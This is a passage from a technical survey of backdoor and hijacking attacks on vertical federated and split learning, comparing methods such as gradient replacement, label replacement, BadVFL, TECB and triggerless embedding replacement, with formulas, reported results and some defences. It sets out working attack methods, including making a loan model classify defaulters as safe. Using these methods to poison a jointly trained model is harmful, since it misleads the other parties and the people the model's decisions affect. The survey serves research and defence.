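3. It applies the chain rule as usual and updates its bottom model with $\gamma g_{\text{rec}}\,\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial \theta}$, where $H_i$ is its embedding of the triggered sample.

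The three-class example shows that a copied gradient is a poor substitute for the one that relabelling the sample would produce. The active party calculated the copied gradient to correct the prediction for the known plane, so the better the model already recognises that plane, the smaller the correction.

| Prediction for the known plane | Its gradient | Gradient with $\gamma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
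| (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | (0.3, −0.6, 0.3) | (3, −6, 3) |
| (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | (0.05, −0.1, 0.05) | (0.5, −1, 0.5) |
| (0.005, 0.99, 0.005) | (0.005, −0.01, 0.005) | (0.05, −0.1, 0.05) |

The relabelled gradient for the triggered dog, (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), stays large until the model classifies the triggered dog as a plane. The copied gradient shrinks once the model classifies the known plane correctly, whether or not the trigger works. It also lowers the scores for "dog" and "ship" equally, although the model only has to stop classifying the image as a dog. Amplification partly offsets the shrinkage, but a factor of 10 is far too strong in the first row, about right in the middle row and too weak in the last.

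Liu, Yi and Chen first tested the copied gradient against a fixed top model. On MNIST, the attacker held the bottom half of each digit and whitened four pixels in 600 of the 60,000 training images. On NUS-WIDE, a set of photographs with text tags, the attacker held the text. The trigger was a text feature that 152 of the 60,000 training samples already had. Only 3 of those 152 showed buildings, the target class, while 125 showed animals. With $\gamma = 10$, the backdoor worked well on both datasets and main task accuracy stayed high.

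### What a trainable top model learns from the same sample

Gradient replacement changes only the attacker's part of the network. If the top model has weights $\psi$, the two parties make these updates after a triggered dog:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\gamma g_{\text{rec}}\,\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial \theta} \qquad\qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta\,\frac{\partial \ell(\cdot,\ \text{dog})}{\partial \psi}$$

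The attacker trains its bottom model towards "plane", while the active party trains the top model towards "dog" on the same embedding.

Suppose that one element of the attacker's embedding is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The top model multiplies this element by a weight $w$ and adds the result to the plane score. When the model gives a triggered dog a 20% chance of being a plane, the gradient for $w$ is 0.2, so the active party lowers $w$ a little. If the backdoor starts to work and the probability rises to 90%, the gradient rises to 0.9 and the active party lowers $w$ much faster. Training therefore counteracts the trigger more strongly as the trigger becomes more successful. The attacker can make the element larger, but once $w$ is negative, this lowers the plane score further.

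Liu, Yi and Chen suggest that the attacker send the triggered embedding only at prediction time. During training, the attacker still computes the embedding and updates its bottom model with the copied gradient, but it sends the active party a random vector, so the top model cannot learn to link the triggered embedding to "dog". In their experiments, the random vectors had a variance of one millionth and were therefore close to zero, so the top model had to classify those samples almost entirely from the other party's features.

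This stops the top model from learning the wrong association but doesn't teach it the right one. The backdoor works only if the bottom model happens to have moved the triggered embedding to a place that the top model already associates with planes, and a copied gradient may not lead there. In a top model with hidden layers, the direction that makes an embedding look more like a plane depends on where the embedding starts, and a triggered dog's embedding starts in a different place from a real plane's.

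When the active party added a trainable layer of 32 nodes, the attack failed on MNIST but still worked on NUS-WIDE. The layer also raised main task accuracy on MNIST from 95.7% to 97.1%, so an active party might well add one without considering backdoors.

### Label replacement: swapping the embeddings too

*Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to systems that protect messages between parties with homomorphic encryption, which lets a party do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without reading them. In these systems, the attacker sees only the gradient for its own weights, averaged over a batch.

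Encryption doesn't prevent relabelling. The attacker can add an encrypted 1 to the entry for the true class and subtract an encrypted 1 from the entry for the target class. In the example, this turns (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) without the attacker seeing either vector. The attacker has to know that the sample is a dog, because it can't read the signs of the encrypted entries. Liu, Zou and colleagues recover the labels by guessing both the labels and the other party's outputs, calculating the averaged gradient that these guesses would produce, and adjusting the guesses until that gradient matches the real one. On CIFAR-10, this recovered 98% of the labels with batches of 128 samples and 89% with batches of 2,048.

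An attacker that knows a few samples of the target class can skip label inference and use a swap:

1. It pairs each triggered sample $i$ with a known target sample $j$.
2. It sends the embedding of the triggered sample in the place of sample $j$'s embedding.
3. The active party compares the resulting prediction with the label of sample $j$, which is "plane", and returns an encrypted gradient.
4. The attacker multiplies this gradient by $\gamma$ and uses it to update its bottom model on sample $i$.

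*FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026) describes the swap in the same direction, replacing target-class embeddings with triggered ones. The direction matters because the gradient now comes from the triggered embedding itself, so it stays large until the model links that embedding to "plane", unlike a gradient copied from a plane that the model already recognises. The top model also trains on the triggered embedding with the label "plane", which copying a gradient cannot make it do. The attacker can send a random vector in the triggered sample's own place, as before.

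This attack changes no labels, so by the usual definition it is clean-label. But Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2025) class it as dirty-label in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning*, because the swap has the same effect as relabelling. However, the other party's features still come from the real plane.

Liu, Zou and colleagues used ten known target samples and a fixed top model that added the parties' outputs. Some settings gave success rates above 90%. When they made $\gamma$ too large, the backdoor still worked but the main task failed.

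Chen, Xiang and colleagues later tuned a version of label replacement for the best attack performance and tested it against a trainable top model. It succeeded 94% of the time on CIFAR-10, 96% on NUS-WIDE, 88% on CINIC-10 and 94% on ImageNette. A trainable top model therefore does not by itself protect against the swap. The attack may be easy to notice, though, because main task accuracy on the three image datasets was 9 to 14 percentage points lower than under VILLAIN.

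### BadVFL: finding target samples and changing their features

When Xuan and colleagues introduced their own attack, BadVFL, in 2023, they wrote that gradient replacement depends heavily on which target sample the attacker knows, ignores the influence of the other parties' features, and lowers main task accuracy because of the random vectors. Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro's *BadVFL* (2023) is a different attack with the same name.

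The arithmetic above supports the first criticism, since a sample that the model classifies easily soon yields a gradient close to zero. It also supports the second. Suppose two parties each contribute 3 points to the known plane's "plane" score and nothing to the other classes. The model then gives "plane" a probability of 99.5%, so the copied gradient produces almost no change. For a triggered dog, the other party might contribute 3 points to "dog", and the copied gradient does not reflect that the attacker would then have to contribute more than 3 points to "plane".

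The third criticism is harder to assess. In the experiments of Xuan and colleagues, gradient replacement reduced main task accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points. BadVFL also sent misleading embeddings for 1% of the samples, but it reduced accuracy by at most 2.4 points. Random vectors may be more harmful than other misleading embeddings, but the amplified gradients could also have caused some of the loss.

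BadVFL looks for samples whose true label is already the target class, without changing the gradients of the poisoned samples. The attacker again starts with one sample known to be a plane. In each batch, it picks five samples, sends the known plane's features through its bottom model in their place, and uses cosine similarity to compare the directions of the returned gradients with that of the known plane's own gradient. VILLAIN does something similar but compares the gradients' sizes.

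In the three-class example, suppose the known plane has the gradient (0.3, −0.4, 0.1). Another plane, with the known plane's features in the attacker's half, might return (0.4, −0.6, 0.2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the known plane's gradient. A dog might return (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), for a similarity of −0.84. The attacker accepts every sample whose similarity is above 0.6. On CIFAR-10 the method made a few mistakes, such as taking dogs for cats, but Xuan and colleagues found that these mistakes did little harm.

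The model tends not to learn a trigger added to an ordinary plane image, as in other clean-label attacks. The attacker therefore first replaces its half of each plane image with its half of a random sample from the same batch, then adds the trigger, so that the trigger is the only feature those halves share.

Xuan and colleagues compared the methods in a setup with two parties, 1% of samples poisoned, and a top model with a single trainable layer. The table gives their results as percentages. BHI contains images of breast tissue, and IMDB contains film reviews.

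| Dataset | Success: gradient replacement | Success: BadVFL, features unchanged | Success: full BadVFL | Accuracy: no attack | Accuracy: gradient replacement | Accuracy: full BadVFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44 | 46 | 95 | 81 | 77 | 81 |
| ImageNet | 19 | 44 | 93 | 80 | 73 | 79 |
| BHI | 99 | 88 | 99 | 92 | 88 | 90 |
| IMDB | 52 | 63 | 99 | 86 | 82 | 85 |

The changed features account for most of BadVFL's advantage. Without them, BadVFL did about as well as gradient replacement on CIFAR-10 and worse on BHI, even though it had found hundreds of target samples and gradient replacement used one. The 52% on IMDB may not indicate a backdoor, because the reviews fall into only two classes and Xuan and colleagues' definition of success rate doesn't exclude reviews that already belong to the target class.

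On ImageNet, the attack succeeded less often once the attacker poisoned more than 3% of the samples. Xuan and colleagues explain that the top model then receives so many misleading embeddings from the attacker that it relies more on the other party.

BadVFL and label replacement use different methods to achieve nearly the same effect. In both, the active party receives the attacker's half of some other object, with the trigger, for a sample whose true label is "plane", so the top model learns the association that the attacker wants. BadVFL can do this with far more samples because it searches for them.

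That search is also the attack's weak point. Xuan and colleagues tried top models with one, two and three hidden layers. The number of layers made little difference on BHI and IMDB, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the attack became less effective as layers were added, because the gradients were less reliable and the attacker picked more samples of the wrong class. When Zhao and colleagues retested BadVFL in 2026 with two-layer top models, it reached 57% on CIFAR-10, down from the original 95%. The extra layer may be part of the reason, although they also used a different optimiser and training schedule. Their retest didn't include gradient replacement or TECB.

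### TECB: poisoning first, then aligning gradients

Chen, Yang and colleagues combined the two approaches in TECB (target-efficient clean backdoor), a two-phase attack. The attacker knows a few target samples and doesn't try to infer any other labels.

In the first, clean backdoor poisoning, the attacker trains a trigger alongside the joint model and uses it to poison that model. Chen, Xiang and colleagues classify TECB as an attack that associates the trigger directly with known target samples. As in the graph attack BVG, the true label of these samples is already the target label, so the attacker does not need to falsify their gradients, and the top model learns the same association.

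The second phase, target gradient alignment, fine-tunes the poisoned model to make the backdoor more effective on difficult tasks with many classes. The name suggests that the attacker uses target-class gradients to steer triggered samples from other classes, much as in gradient replacement. If so, the order of the phases makes sense, because an attacker that only replaces gradients must link the trigger to the target class while the top model trains against that link. In TECB, the top model has already learned the link from correctly labelled samples, and the second phase only has to extend it to samples from other classes, such as dogs and ships.

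Chen, Yang and colleagues reported success rates above 97% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 with 0.1% of target labels known. The percentage presumably refers to the whole training set, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and 0.1% of those would be half an image. In the full CIFAR-100 training set of 50,000 images, 0.1% is 50 images, many more than the single sample that BadVFL starts from.

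### What each method assumes

| Method | What the attacker needs to know | What the top model learns about the trigger | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled gradient | Which output stands for the target class, and each triggered sample's label if gradients are encrypted | Nothing, because it is fixed | Not tested separately |
| Copied gradient | One target sample | The true label, or nothing if the attacker sends random vectors | Good with a fixed top model; 19–99% with one trainable layer |
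| Label replacement | A few target samples (ten in the original tests) | The target class | Above 90% in some settings with a fixed top model; 88–96% with a trainable one |
| BadVFL | One target sample | The target class | 93–99% with one trainable layer; lower with more layers on two of four datasets |
| TECB | 0.1% of target labels | The target class | Above 97% on three datasets |

The success rates come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The third column is a better guide to what will happen when the top model is trainable. Copying the gradient is the only method in the table that has to work against a trainable top model that is never trained on the trigger together with the target label.

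An attacker may be able to tell from the gradients whether the top model is fixed or trainable. If the active party only adds the outputs and applies a softmax, each gradient has exactly one negative entry and its entries sum to zero, as in (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Gradients from a trainable top model don't generally follow this pattern. The attacker can't make this check when the parties encrypt the gradients for individual samples. Label replacement would then be safer than copying a gradient, since it doesn't depend on the top model being fixed.

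## Choosing and optimising the trigger when the classifier is hidden

Liu, Yi and Chen attacked MNIST with a trigger of four white pixels, chosen in advance and independently of the model. A passive party can often do better by fitting the trigger to the model it is attacking. It can choose where in its features to put the trigger, what pattern to use and how strong to make it. It can also choose which samples to attack (the source class), which class the model should misclassify them as, and whether to alter its input or its embedding.

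If the attacker had the whole model, it could find the best input trigger $\delta$ by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ell\big(F(G_a(x_{a,i}+\delta),\,H_{b,i}),\,t\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon$$

Here $x_{a,i}$ is the attacker's part of sample $i$, $G_a$ is its bottom model, $H_{b,i}$ stands for the other parties' embeddings, and $F$ is the top model. $S$ is a set of source-class samples and $t$ is the target class. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the trigger small, and the attacker can also confine it to a patch of the image. For an embedding trigger, the attacker adds $\delta$ to the bottom model's output instead of its input, which gives $F(G_a(x_{a,i})+\delta,\,H_{b,i})$.

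A passive party can compute $G_a$, but it doesn't have $F$ and never sees $H_b$. It can fill the gap in several ways:

- It can train its own small classifier on its embeddings, using a few labelled samples.
- It can bring the triggered embedding close to the embeddings of target-class samples, on the assumption that the top model treats similar embeddings alike.
- It can use the gradients that the active party returns in training, which already reflect $F$ and $H_b$.
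- If it sees the model's predictions, it can make small changes and watch what happens.

Attackers also differ in how they keep the trigger inconspicuous. VILLAIN scales a fixed pattern to the normal variation of the embedding instead of optimising the trigger. *Silent Poisoning* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) penalises statistically unusual embeddings in its objective, both for an input attack guided by the returned gradients and for an attack that steers embeddings towards the target class.

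### BadVFL: position, noise and similar classes

Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro's *BadVFL*, which is unrelated to the attack of that name by Xuan and colleagues, combines a home-made classifier with distances between embeddings. Suppose the attacker wants the model to mistake dogs for cats:

1. It takes part honestly until the joint model is fairly accurate. It then trains a classifier on the embeddings of some labelled auxiliary images and uses it to infer the labels of the training samples.
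2. It copies some dog images. In each copy, it finds the small window of pixels where a change would affect the classifier's loss most, and puts the trigger there. A map of this sensitivity is called a saliency map.
3. It adds faint noise to some of the cat images so that their embeddings move close to those of the triggered dogs.
4. It submits the noisy cats in ordinary training and keeps adjusting the noise as its bottom model changes.

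For a cat image $x^{c}$ and a dog image $x^{d}$, the third step amounts to

$$\min_{\lVert\nu\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\ \big\lVert G_a(x^{c}+\nu)-G_a(x^{d}+\delta)\big\rVert^2$$

where $\nu$ is the noise. The active party then receives something that resembles the embedding of a triggered dog, along with the true label "cat", and the top model learns to connect the two. The equation in the paper puts the size limit on the trigger in the dog images instead. But the paper's step-by-step description puts the noise on the cats, and that version gives the top model the label the attacker needs.

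Naseri and colleagues tested the attack with two parties, each holding half of every image. On CIFAR-10, with noise on 10% of the target class, the attack succeeded 85% of the time and lowered main task accuracy from 81% to 77%. Placing the trigger at random instead of by saliency reduced the success rate to 62%. Shrinking the window from 5×5 to 3×3 pixels reduced it only to 79%.

Timing mattered even more. If the attacker stopped inferring labels after 10 of the 100 training rounds, many of the inferred labels were wrong and the attack succeeded only 35% of the time. If it stopped at round 90, too little training remained for the top model to learn the trigger, and the success rate was 37%. Stopping at round 60 gave the best result.

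The attacker can also pick classes that are easy to confuse, by computing the average distance between the embeddings of each pair of classes and attacking the closest pair. This was dogs and cats on CIFAR-10, and bees and beetles on CIFAR-100. With noise on 5% of the target class, attacking the closest pair instead of a supposedly random one raised success from 72% to 84% on CIFAR-10 and from 64% to 78% on CIFAR-100. The comparison may understate the benefit, because the random pairs were already fairly similar: aeroplanes and cars on CIFAR-10, and buses and trains on CIFAR-100. An attacker who needs a particular mistake, such as an approved loan, can't choose the classes this way.

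### Alternating between the trigger and the model

*Universal Adversarial Backdoor Attacks to Fool Vertical Federated Learning in Cloud-Edge Collaboration* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) optimises the pattern itself, using the gradients that the active party returns. The attack is for tasks with two unevenly sized classes, such as predicting which borrowers will default, and needs no labelled samples. It is called "universal" because it produces one trigger for all samples.

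The trigger and the model depend on each other, because the best trigger depends on the model's weights and the attacker changes those weights by training on the trigger. Chen, Du and colleagues therefore write the attack as a two-level problem:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(f_{w(\delta)}(x_i+\delta),\,1-t\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad w(\delta)\in\arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

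The classes are 0 (repaid) and 1 (defaulted), so $1-t$ is the non-target class, which the attacker wants to avoid. The trigger changes only the attacker's features. In the upper problem, the attacker looks for a trigger that makes the model as wrong as possible on $M$ samples of the non-target class. In the lower problem, all parties train the model on $N$ samples that carry the trigger and keep their true labels.

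The upper problem still requires some samples of the non-target class. The attacker finds them from the size of the gradient, which is proportional to $|p-y|$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of default. If defaults are rare and the model gives a typical borrower a 7% chance of default, this factor is 0.07 for someone who repaid and 0.93 for someone who defaulted. To make defaulters look safe, the attacker takes the samples with the largest gradients in each batch, assumes that they are defaulters, and updates the trigger:

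$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_\delta\ell)\big)$$

The graph attack BVG uses nearly the same update but with a minus sign, because it lowers the loss on known target samples, while the attacker here raises the loss on presumed non-target samples. Raising the loss moves a prediction away from "defaulted", and therefore towards "repaid", because there are only two classes. With ten classes, the same step wouldn't determine which of the other nine the model predicts.

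The attacker does all this during a single pass through the training data. For each batch, the attacker adds the current trigger to every sample, the parties update the model, and the attacker updates the trigger using the returned gradients. Chen, Du and colleagues tested the attack with two parties on loan records from LendingClub, an online lender, and Zhongyuan Bank. The table gives success rates in per cent. The "clean model" column shows how often the model made the attacker's desired mistake without any attack. The last column is for an attacker who could also change labels, which a real passive party can't do.

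| Dataset and target class | Clean model | Universal adversarial backdoor | Random trigger with changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub, repaid | 32.2 | 99.5 | 85.9 |
| LendingClub, defaulted | 0.04 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Zhongyuan, repaid | 66.4 | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| Zhongyuan, defaulted | 6.5 | 89.7 | 96.9 |

The attack left predictions on ordinary inputs about as good as before. The 100% success rate on Zhongyuan overstates the attack's effect, because the clean model already classified two thirds of the defaulters as safe. In the hardest case, where the target on Zhongyuan was "defaulted", the success rate had a standard deviation of 15 points across runs.

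These triggers were also large. On LendingClub, the attacker could change each feature by up to 0.08 per batch, so no feature could move by more than 6.8 over the 85 batches in one pass. On Zhongyuan, 36 batches with steps of 0.2 give at most 7.2. The limit $\epsilon$ was 10 on both datasets, so it never constrained the trigger. Chen, Du and colleagues argue that the trigger needn't be inconspicuous because nobody else sees the attacker's features, although the active party does see the resulting embeddings.

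It is harder to say how much of this success comes from a backdoor. During the attack, every sample carries the trigger and keeps its true label, so the trigger gives no information about the class. The lower problem therefore trains the model to classify correctly despite the trigger, which Chen, Du and colleagues give as one reason for attacking in only one pass. The attacker may mainly have found a change to its features that would also fool an honestly trained model. A much cruder attack in the same experiments makes this plausible. An attacker who had not interfered with training reached 95% on Zhongyuan, with "defaulted" as the target, by reversing the sign of its embeddings at prediction time and multiplying them by 20. The same attack reached only 11% when the other class was the target.

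### Building the trigger in the embedding

An attacker that works on the embedding can avoid much of this search. Suppose the top model is a single linear layer with weights $W_a$ for the attacker's embedding and $W_b$ for the others. Adding $\delta$ to the attacker's embedding changes the class scores to

$$W_a(H_a+\delta)+W_bH_b = (W_aH_a+W_bH_b)+W_a\delta$$

The embedding trigger adds the same amount, $W_a\delta$, to the scores of every sample, whatever the other parties send. The effect of an input trigger varies between samples, because the change it makes to the embedding depends on the rest of the input. If the top model has hidden layers, the effect of an embedding trigger also varies, but the attacker still controls exactly what it sends to the top model.

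*Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) derives the trigger from embeddings of the target class. Later papers call the attack BackSplitVFL or BASL. According to *Is the Trigger Essential?*, the attacker groups similar embeddings and uses mean shift, which repeatedly moves a point to the average of its neighbours, to find where they are densest. The attacker then multiplies the resulting vector by a scaling factor so that it outweighs the other parties' embeddings.

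He, Shen and colleagues cap the trigger's individual elements and overall length at the largest values among clean embeddings. Zhao and colleagues found this limit too loose to hide triggered embeddings. For example, if 99% of clean embeddings have a length below 15 and the longest has a length of 40, a triggered embedding of length 39 respects the limit, but an active party that checks every embedding longer than 15 will find it.

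The attack's measured success varies widely. In the two-party tests of *Is the Trigger Essential?*, it reached 70% on MNIST but only 16% on CIFAR-10, while Zhao and colleagues measured 88% on CIFAR-10. A shortage of labels may explain part of the gap, because the attack requires several known target samples and the attackers in *Is the Trigger Essential?* had only one per class.

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) introduced two more embedding attacks, LMP and PMP, in *Targeted Poisoning Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning via Embedding Manipulation*. According to Zhao and colleagues, both attacks assume the attacker knows some target-class labels and use a different trigger for each target class. Neither limits the trigger's size. The original experiments used a one-layer top model, which favours embedding triggers if the layer is linear, as the equation above shows. With two layers,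 Zhao and colleagues measured 92% for LMP and 50% for PMP on CIFAR-10. Across six datasets, LMP ranged from 36% to almost 100% and PMP from 30% to 94%.

### Using the model's predictions as feedback

In *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues consider a passive party that sees the predicted probabilities, for example because it uses them to advise its own customers. In replay, the simpler of their two attacks, the attacker stores the embeddings of applicants whom the model approved with high confidence and sends one of these embeddings in place of a rejected applicant's.

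The other attack, generation, computes a stronger embedding than any real applicant has. The attacker starts with a vector of zeros, $v$, and tries to reduce

$$\ell(v)=\max_{i\neq t}F(v)_i-F(v)_t$$

where $F(v)_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$ when the attacker sends $v$. The value is negative once the target class is the most likely. Without access to the top model, the attacker can't calculate a gradient, so it estimates one from two predictions per element:

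$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_i}\approx\frac{\ell(v+he_i)-\ell(v-he_i)}{2h}$$

The vector $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 30% chance of approval and a 70% chance of rejection, so $\ell=0.4$. With $h=0.01$, raising one element changes $\ell$ to 0.398 and lowering it changes $\ell$ to 0.402. The estimated slope is −0.2, so the attacker raises that element. Qiu and colleagues allow 300 steps, which take 600 predictions, and prepare a separate vector for each pair of source and target classes.

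This works better when the attacker holds more of the features. On two-class datasets of company bankruptcies, advertising clicks and film reviews, generation succeeded almost 99% of the time when the attacker held more than 30% of the features. On photographs of faces showing different emotions, the attacker needed 90% of the features to reach that rate.

The attacks so far leave training unchanged. In a stronger version, the attacker also knows 1% of the target-class samples (50 images on CIFAR-10) and adds the same random noise to their embeddings during training. It then starts its search from that noise instead of zero. When the attacker held half the features on CIFAR-10, this raised the generation attack's success rate from about 60% to over 90% and the replay attack's from 30% to 47%.

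The noise rarely worked as a trigger by itself. When the attacker held 30% of the CIFAR-10 features and poisoned 1% of the target class, adding the noise at prediction time succeeded close to 0% of the time. Poisoning 9% of the class raised the success rate to just over 10%. Planting the noise seems to have made the top model more sensitive to the attacker's embeddings, which the attacker's search at prediction time then exploited. An attacker that can't see predictions can run the search on a classifier it builds itself, but it then generally needs more than half the features, or about 30% for two-class tasks.

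Qiu and colleagues also tested every pair of CIFAR-10 classes with 30% of the features. The attack caused horses to be classified as deer 87% of the time and as cars 0.01% of the time, which supports choosing similar classes. However, it caused deer to be classified as horses only 51% of the time. The average distance between deer and horses is the same in both directions, so a distance rule like the one in *BadVFL* can be used to choose a promising pair, but not to decide which class should be the target.

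### Replacing an embedding without planting a trigger

*Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) removes the attack on training altogether, and its attacker doesn't need to see predictions. The attacker trains honestly and records its embeddings. Afterwards, it uses one labelled example per class to sort the recorded embeddings into classes and finds the centre $c_t$ of the target class. At prediction time it sends

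$$\tilde H=\eta\,c_t+\xi$$

The factor $\eta$ amplifies the embedding, and $\xi$ is random noise that keeps the attacker from sending the same vector every time. The attacker can do this for every sample or only for samples it believes belong to a chosen source class.

Amplifying the attacker's embedding compensates for the influence of the other parties. With four passive parties that contribute equally, the three honest ones together have three times the attacker's influence. If the top model is linear, multiplying the attacker's embedding by 3 triples its contribution to every class score. In the experiments, attack success levelled off once the amplification factor $\eta$ passed the ratio of honest parties to attackers, and fell when $\eta$ exceeded about twice that ratio.

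The table compares the attack with VILLAIN, BadVFL by Naseri and colleagues, and the attack by He, Shen and colleagues. It gives the percentage of altered samples that the model assigned to the target class. Criteo contains records of ad clicks.

| Dataset | Passive parties | Triggerless attack | Best of the three other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 94.0 | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 86.1 | 11.6 |
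| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 85.1 | 9.2 |
| CINIC-10 | 4 | 88.5 | 4.9 |
| Criteo | 3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The gap on the image datasets probably exaggerates the new attack's advantage. VILLAIN scored 1.9% on MNIST with four parties in this test, but Bai and colleagues had reported 87% with sixteen. The comparison is also uneven because VILLAIN keeps its trigger within the normal variation of the embedding, while the triggerless attacker multiplies its whole embedding. With two parties, VILLAIN reached at least 98% on all five datasets, so the new attack had little room to improve on it.

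On CINIC-10, the attack's success rate fell from 92% with four passive parties to 75% with 16 and 54% with 32. The abstract reports high performance even with 32 parties, and 54% is far above chance with ten classes, but almost half of the attempts failed. When the attacker altered only samples it believed belonged to a chosen source class, the model misclassified 65% of the altered samples that actually belonged to that class, plus or minus 15 points.

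Whether this counts as a backdoor depends on the definition. The argument for calling it one is that the model is accurate until a dishonest party chooses to interfere, and then it gives the answer that party chose. A passive party takes part in every prediction, so unlike a client in horizontal federated learning, it doesn't need to plant anything first.

By the usual definition, though, the triggerless attack isn't a backdoor, because the attacker doesn't interfere with training. The top model has learned only to classify embeddings typical of planes as planes, as it should. Qiu and colleagues' replay attack works in much the same way, and they describe it as hijacking the model, which seems the better term for the triggerless attack too.

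The distinction matters to an active party that wants to repair its model. Retraining from scratch with an honest passive party would remove a planted association, but the triggerless attack is designed for a model that all parties trained honestly. On CIFAR-10, pruning suspicious neurons from the top model left the attack's success rate at 84%, as did finding and unlearning poisoned training samples. Checking embedding lengths at prediction time was more effective there and on MNIST. When the active party replaced any embedding longer than any its sender had sent in training, the success rate fell from 85% to 36% on CIFAR-10 and from 94% to 0.1% on MNIST. On CINIC-10, where honest embeddings vary more in length, it was still 63%.

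## Rebuilding the hidden part of the model with a surrogate

A passive party can't see the top of the model, while a server in split learning can't see the client's first layers and so can't tell what embedding an image with a trigger will produce.

A server that keeps running its layers after training can tamper with predictions directly, so it has little need for a backdoor. A backdoor is more useful if the client later joins the two parts and runs the whole model itself, or if the server's operator wants to let an accomplice fool the model with an image.

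Let $f_c$ be the client's first layers, $f_s$ the server's layers, $x$ an image and $\tilde{x}$ the same image with the trigger. The server can't compute $f_c(\tilde{x})$, so it trains a surrogate, $\hat{f}_c$, on auxiliary data and uses $\hat{f}_c(\tilde{x})$ as an estimate. What matters most is how the trigger changes the embedding:

$$u = \hat{f}_c(\tilde{x}) - \hat{f}_c(x), \qquad v = f_c(\tilde{x}) - f_c(x)$$

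Suppose the server trains its layers to respond to the surrogate's embedding change, $u$, and that their response grows linearly with a change's component along $u$. If the real trigger changes the embedding by $v$, it produces a fraction $(u\cdot v)/\lVert u\rVert^2$ of the planned response. With $u = (4, 0, 0)$, the fraction is 1 if $v$ is also $(4, 0, 0)$, and one half if $v$ is $(2, 3, 1)$. If $v$ is $(0, 4, 0)$, the real trigger has no effect, although it changes the embedding just as much. This can easily happen because two networks trained separately may learn the same features in a different order. Real layers aren't linear, but the surrogate still has to predict roughly which coordinates change and by how much.

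### A surrogate client and an autoencoder

Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, tested two attacks by a server that has the labels and knows the architecture of the client's layers. The server also has as much labelled data as each client, drawn from the same distribution. On CIFAR-10, that was 25,000 images with one client and 6,250 with seven.

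In one attack, the server runs a surrogate client alongside the honest ones. Half of the surrogate's images carry the trigger, an 8×8 square of random pixels. The server combines the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{honest}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{surrogate}}$$

Tajalli and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.5 down to 0.04, hoping that the combined loss would also influence the honest client. It shouldn't do so directly, because the surrogate's loss doesn't depend on the honest client's embedding. By the chain rule, the gradient for that embedding is $\alpha$ times the ordinary one. The server's layers learn to recognise the trigger as the surrogate encodes it. The honest client may encode the trigger differently, since it starts from different weights and shares only the server's layers with the surrogate.

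The attack did best on MNIST, where it reached a 100% success rate with a small convolutional network called StripNet. With ResNet9 on the same dataset, the success rate stayed near zero in all but two settings. The attack mostly failed on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although it reached almost 79% on each with StripNet in the best setting.

The position of the cut had a large effect on the attack's success. With LeNet, another small network, the researchers cut after the first convolution, after the pooling step that follows it, or after the second convolution. On MNIST, the attack often worked at the first two positions, but adding the second convolution to the client's side stopped it completely.

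Tajalli and colleagues suggest that MNIST digits are so simple that a shallow client passes the trigger on in recognisable form without having learned it. To test this, they replaced the digits with handwritten letters, and the attack worked about as well. It also worked with only 10,000 MNIST training images, but still did poorly on Fashion-MNIST when they used five classes instead of ten. The kind of image therefore seems to matter more than the number of images or classes. Trigger size also mattered, as success on MNIST never exceeded 30% in early tests with a 4×4 square.

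The other attack tries to change the client's layers as well:

1. The server trains two copies of the whole model on its own data, one with clean images and one with triggered images.
2. It collects pairs of embeddings. Each pair consists of the clean copy's embedding of an image and the poisoned copy's embedding of the same image with the trigger.
3. It trains an autoencoder to convert clean embeddings into poisoned ones.
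4. During the real training, it passes half of the clients' embeddings through the autoencoder and returns the gradients for the converted embeddings.

Success was close to zero in most settings. Tajalli and colleagues explain why using a simplified network with one neuron per layer. The gradient for a weight is the gradient from the layer above multiplied by the weight's input, and the server controls only the gradient from above. If a weight's input is 0.2 for the clean image and would be 0.8 for the triggered one, the server would have to send a gradient four times as large to imitate training on the triggered image, but it doesn't know either input.

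Even knowing the numbers might not help when a neuron has several inputs. Suppose the trigger turns a black pixel white, so a neuron's two inputs change from $(0.5, 0)$ to $(0.5, 1)$. The client trains only on the clean image, where the second input is 0, so the gradient for the second weight is zero whatever the server sends. A convolution applies the same weights across the whole image, so its weights do change, but in response to ordinary image content.

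Tajalli and colleagues concluded that split learning was highly resistant to this kind of attack. Later researchers got better results by making the surrogate and the client encode images in a similar way.

### SFI: pulling the client towards the surrogate

*How to backdoor split learning* (2023) describes a server that builds a surrogate, called a "shadow model", which encodes images containing the trigger differently from other images. The server then uses gradients to steer the client's layers towards this surrogate.

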